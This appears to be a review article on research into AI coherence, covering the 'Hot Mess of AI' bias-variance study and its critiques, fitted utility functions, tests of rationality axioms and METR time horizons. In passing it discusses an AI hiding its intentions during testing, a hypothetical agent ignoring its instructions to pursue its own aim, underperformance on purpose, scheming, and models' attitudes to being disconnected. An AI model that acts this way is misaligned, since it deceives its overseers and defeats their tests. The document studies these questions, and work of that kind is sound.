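Sohl-Dickstein also co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers expect a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal to show bias, and an erratic model to show variance.

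Error = Bias² + Variance

Variance share = Variance / Error

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, so variance makes up 75 per cent of its total error of 0.40. A better model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.10, so variance makes up 83 per cent of its total error of 0.12. The second model is both less biased and less erratic, and its variance share is higher only because squared bias fell proportionally more than variance.

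The measure is easiest to interpret for a test that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes in a proportion p of runs, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error is 1 − p, so the variance share is p. A model that passes 27 of 30 runs has a share of 90 per cent, and one that passes 3 has a share of 10 per cent. Over many tests of equal weight, the share is the chance that a model would pass if it retried a test it had just failed.

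Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge). For these they used a related formula that compares probability distributions, and found similar patterns with squared error.
- The 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where a model edits real code and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about a model's attitudes, for example to being disconnected.
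- An artificial optimisation problem, for which they trained their own small models.

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It was done in summer 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

The clearest pattern is that the variance share rises with the length of reasoning. When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model spent on them, the share was higher in every setting for the questions that took longer. Those questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more than the median amount of reasoning had a much higher variance share than shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run.

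Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. For the better model in the example above, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 0.10 to 0.01 and the variance share from 83 to 33 per cent. But agents usually can't average over repeated attempts when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

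The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size, though those results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not follow it on the hardest questions. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted the variance share better than model size did.

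The trend was clearer in the artificial problem. The task was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. Hägele and colleagues generated 20,000 downhill paths with a simple optimisation algorithm, then trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error. The researchers suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

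This experiment measures a slightly different kind of inconsistency, the variance across different starting points. The models always chose their most probable prediction, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have produced the same path.

Hägele and colleagues think their results suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives, which they don't think were a meaningful problem in their tasks. If developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias may dominate models' errors as the models improve.

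### What the variance share leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly argues that the variance share, the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a share of almost 100 per cent, but it would hardly ever make mistakes and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would have a share of zero. The critic also points out that a model hiding its intentions would behave well during tests, where its only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, so it would seem erratic and friendly.

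The critic thinks the artificial problem provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. The small models failed because they couldn't follow the path, which is weak evidence about whether a capable system would want to go somewhere else.

In reply, the research team agreed with some of these points. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, that they hadn't studied whether the errors *within* a single run fit together, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, on the ICLR 2026 conference page, says that models become "more incoherent" with longer reasoning. The revised abstract limits this claim to the models' failures and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence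 as "inconsistent".

A model can vary between runs and still pursue one goal consistently within each run. Suppose an AI travel agent ignores its instructions and settles on its own aim in each run, which might be the cheapest trip, the fastest trip or the one with the most museums. Every run pursues its aim competently, but the trips differ, so much of the error counts as variance. One commenter who defended the research thought such a system would be unstable, since it might forget its aim from one day to the next, choose another and make no progress. This is a good reply for work that lasts several days, but it is weaker for a single run, where the aim can stay in the model's written reasoning.

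The same commenter gave the best argument that the measure is relevant. If AI systems learn to be capable more reliably than they learn the right goal, their failures should be consistent, like those of the game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against systems becoming capable while learning the wrong goal. He still thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

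A second critique is that the questions themselves could explain why longer runs produce more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can justify any of them. Answers would then vary more in long runs even if reasoning for longer didn't make a model more erratic. Comparing long and short runs on the same question can't rule this out, because the explanation applies to each question separately.

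The main result is a real finding, though its cause is uncertain. Another commenter thought it was obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but more mistakes don't automatically mean a higher variance share. On a single pass-or-fail test, a model that fails more often has a *lower* share. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

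Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because systems that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible systems that change over time. The first critic responds with a quote from Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the point that systems that write grammatical English are extremely rare too. Developers train systems rather than picking them at random, and they increasingly train them to succeed at difficult tasks.

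### Utility functions fitted to choices

Other researchers test whether a model's choices fit a utility function, which is much closer to coherence as the axioms define it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to say which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

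They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. Their model gives each outcome x a range of possible utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and predicts

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. If its preferences go round in circles, no set of utilities will fit them well.

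The fit improved as models became larger. When the researchers picked three outcomes at random, the largest models' preferences among them formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by tossing a coin. This tests transitivity but doesn't involve uncertainty, so they also compared each model's fitted utility for a lottery with the lottery's expected utility. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as those of who would win an election.

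Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Simple probes could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

A model forced to answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, so an even split between the two answers could mean either a gap or indifference. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign that preferences are more complete.

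Commenters also objected that the models were asked which state of the world they would prefer, which may differ from what they would bring about if they had the power. They added that the models couldn't reason before answering, and that surveys of this kind measure stated preferences, whether of people or models. One commenter thought that "utility maximizer" was probably a large overstatement but that the finding of reasonably consistent ethical preferences would stand.

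Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these utilities affect anything else. They repeated the procedure with seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

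The models showed no sign of trying harder for the outcomes they preferred, though they should have if they cared about those outcomes. When other language models compared the work without seeing the prizes, they favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since their work was judged better in 76.8 per cent of comparisons when they were told that the competition was important and that they had to do well. They did worse when the prize was harmful, winning 40.5 per cent of comparisons with a version that had no prize.

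This is fairly strong evidence that a consistent ranking needn't motivate a model. The results for harmful prizes complicate this conclusion, because they show that consequences can affect the quality of a model's work. But the researchers chose those prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a general tendency to pursue preferred outcomes.

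The utilities also vary with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which the models would exchange one outcome for another changed by large factors. These rates matter because a ranking alone doesn't determine choices between gambles, as with the two players in the Two Coins Game.

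### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across several families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that didn't. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, nearly always took a gamble when its average payout was higher than the certain payout. But when the prompt told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled. So a model can be fairly consistent under one prompt and have quite different preferences under another.

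Scores depend heavily on which conditions are tested. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), most models scored close to the maximum for completeness, and continuity was at the maximum wherever the researchers could measure it. Both conditions are easy to meet, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that continuity rules nothing out when there are only finitely many options. The models did worst on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. (This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B, also failed almost completely to treat identical options alike, because they strongly favoured options in certain positions.

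Moral choices are harder to fit to a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports five models' choices in 12 sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and in the order of the options. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but only 8 did so decisively, with the model making the same choice at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, 6 of them decisively.

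Changing the type of question causes similar problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that six models gave numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels that no single stable utility in dollars could explain. The judgements disagreed most between different types of question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that choices can also change with the order of the options and the persona a model adopts. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a related finding that the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

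Some evidence suggests that more capable models are more coherent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Cedro and colleagues in which models chose between options such as a discount and a shorter wait. Larger and newer models had more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. But according to *Revealed Rationality*, language models are still incoherent enough that researchers have built money pumps and Dutch books that extract money from them.

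### Long tasks

Several people who commented on the hot mess research thought its premise conflicted with AI agents' progress on long tasks. METR measures this progress with a *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In its January 2026 estimates, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

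METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but neither caveat reverses the trend.

Long tasks require persistence because small errors accumulate. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model needs to get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time to have an even chance of finishing. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.93 per cent. Longer horizons therefore suggest that models make fewer mistakes per step or have become better at noticing and correcting them.

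But a horizon doesn't show whether a model's failures are consistent. Suppose two models each complete half of a set of four-hour tasks. One always succeeds at the same half and fails at the rest, so its variance share is zero. The other has an even chance on every task, so its share is 50 per cent. A long horizon also doesn't show that a model has goals of its own, because METR supplies the task. And the 2025 experiments with towers of blocks suggested that a model may complete a task without trying as hard as it could.

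One commenter distinguishes a system's *absolute* coherence, its ability to combine many actions towards a result, from its *relative* coherence, how well its parts work together compared with how well they could. Google can do far more today than when it had ten employees, but its departments probably coordinate less well than those ten people did. This distinction helps to reconcile the long time horizons with the 2023 survey, because time horizons are evidence about absolute coherence, while the survey's raters may have been judging relative coherence.

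### Where the results conflict

The variance share is independent of how consistent a model's preferences are, so it can't contradict the evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences. For example, a model that always preferred passing a test to failing it, but passed only nine times in ten, would have perfectly consistent preferences and a variance share of 90 per cent.

The findings about reasoning also conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Tak and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, and found that reasoning makes models more consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of models that all reason, and found more erratic errors in the longer runs. When they deliberately gave models more time to reason, errors usually became slightly *less* erratic, which fits Tak and colleagues' result.

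Studies conflict on whether fitted utilities guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions, while Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities had no effect on the quality of a model's work. The difference is better explained by the tasks than by the age of the models, since Zhou and Ackerman tested newer ones. Naming a painting to save is still answering a question about preferences, whereas writing a better essay requires a preference to influence some other activity. The argument that coherent systems will gather resources depends on preferences influencing other activities in this way.

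Tests of the axioms also give conflicting results, though mostly because some are easier to pass than others. Models tend to look consistent when researchers ask one kind of question in one context, and less consistent when the kind of question or the context changes. So if a larger model answers a single questionnaire more consistently, that is weak evidence that one utility function describes its choices in every context.
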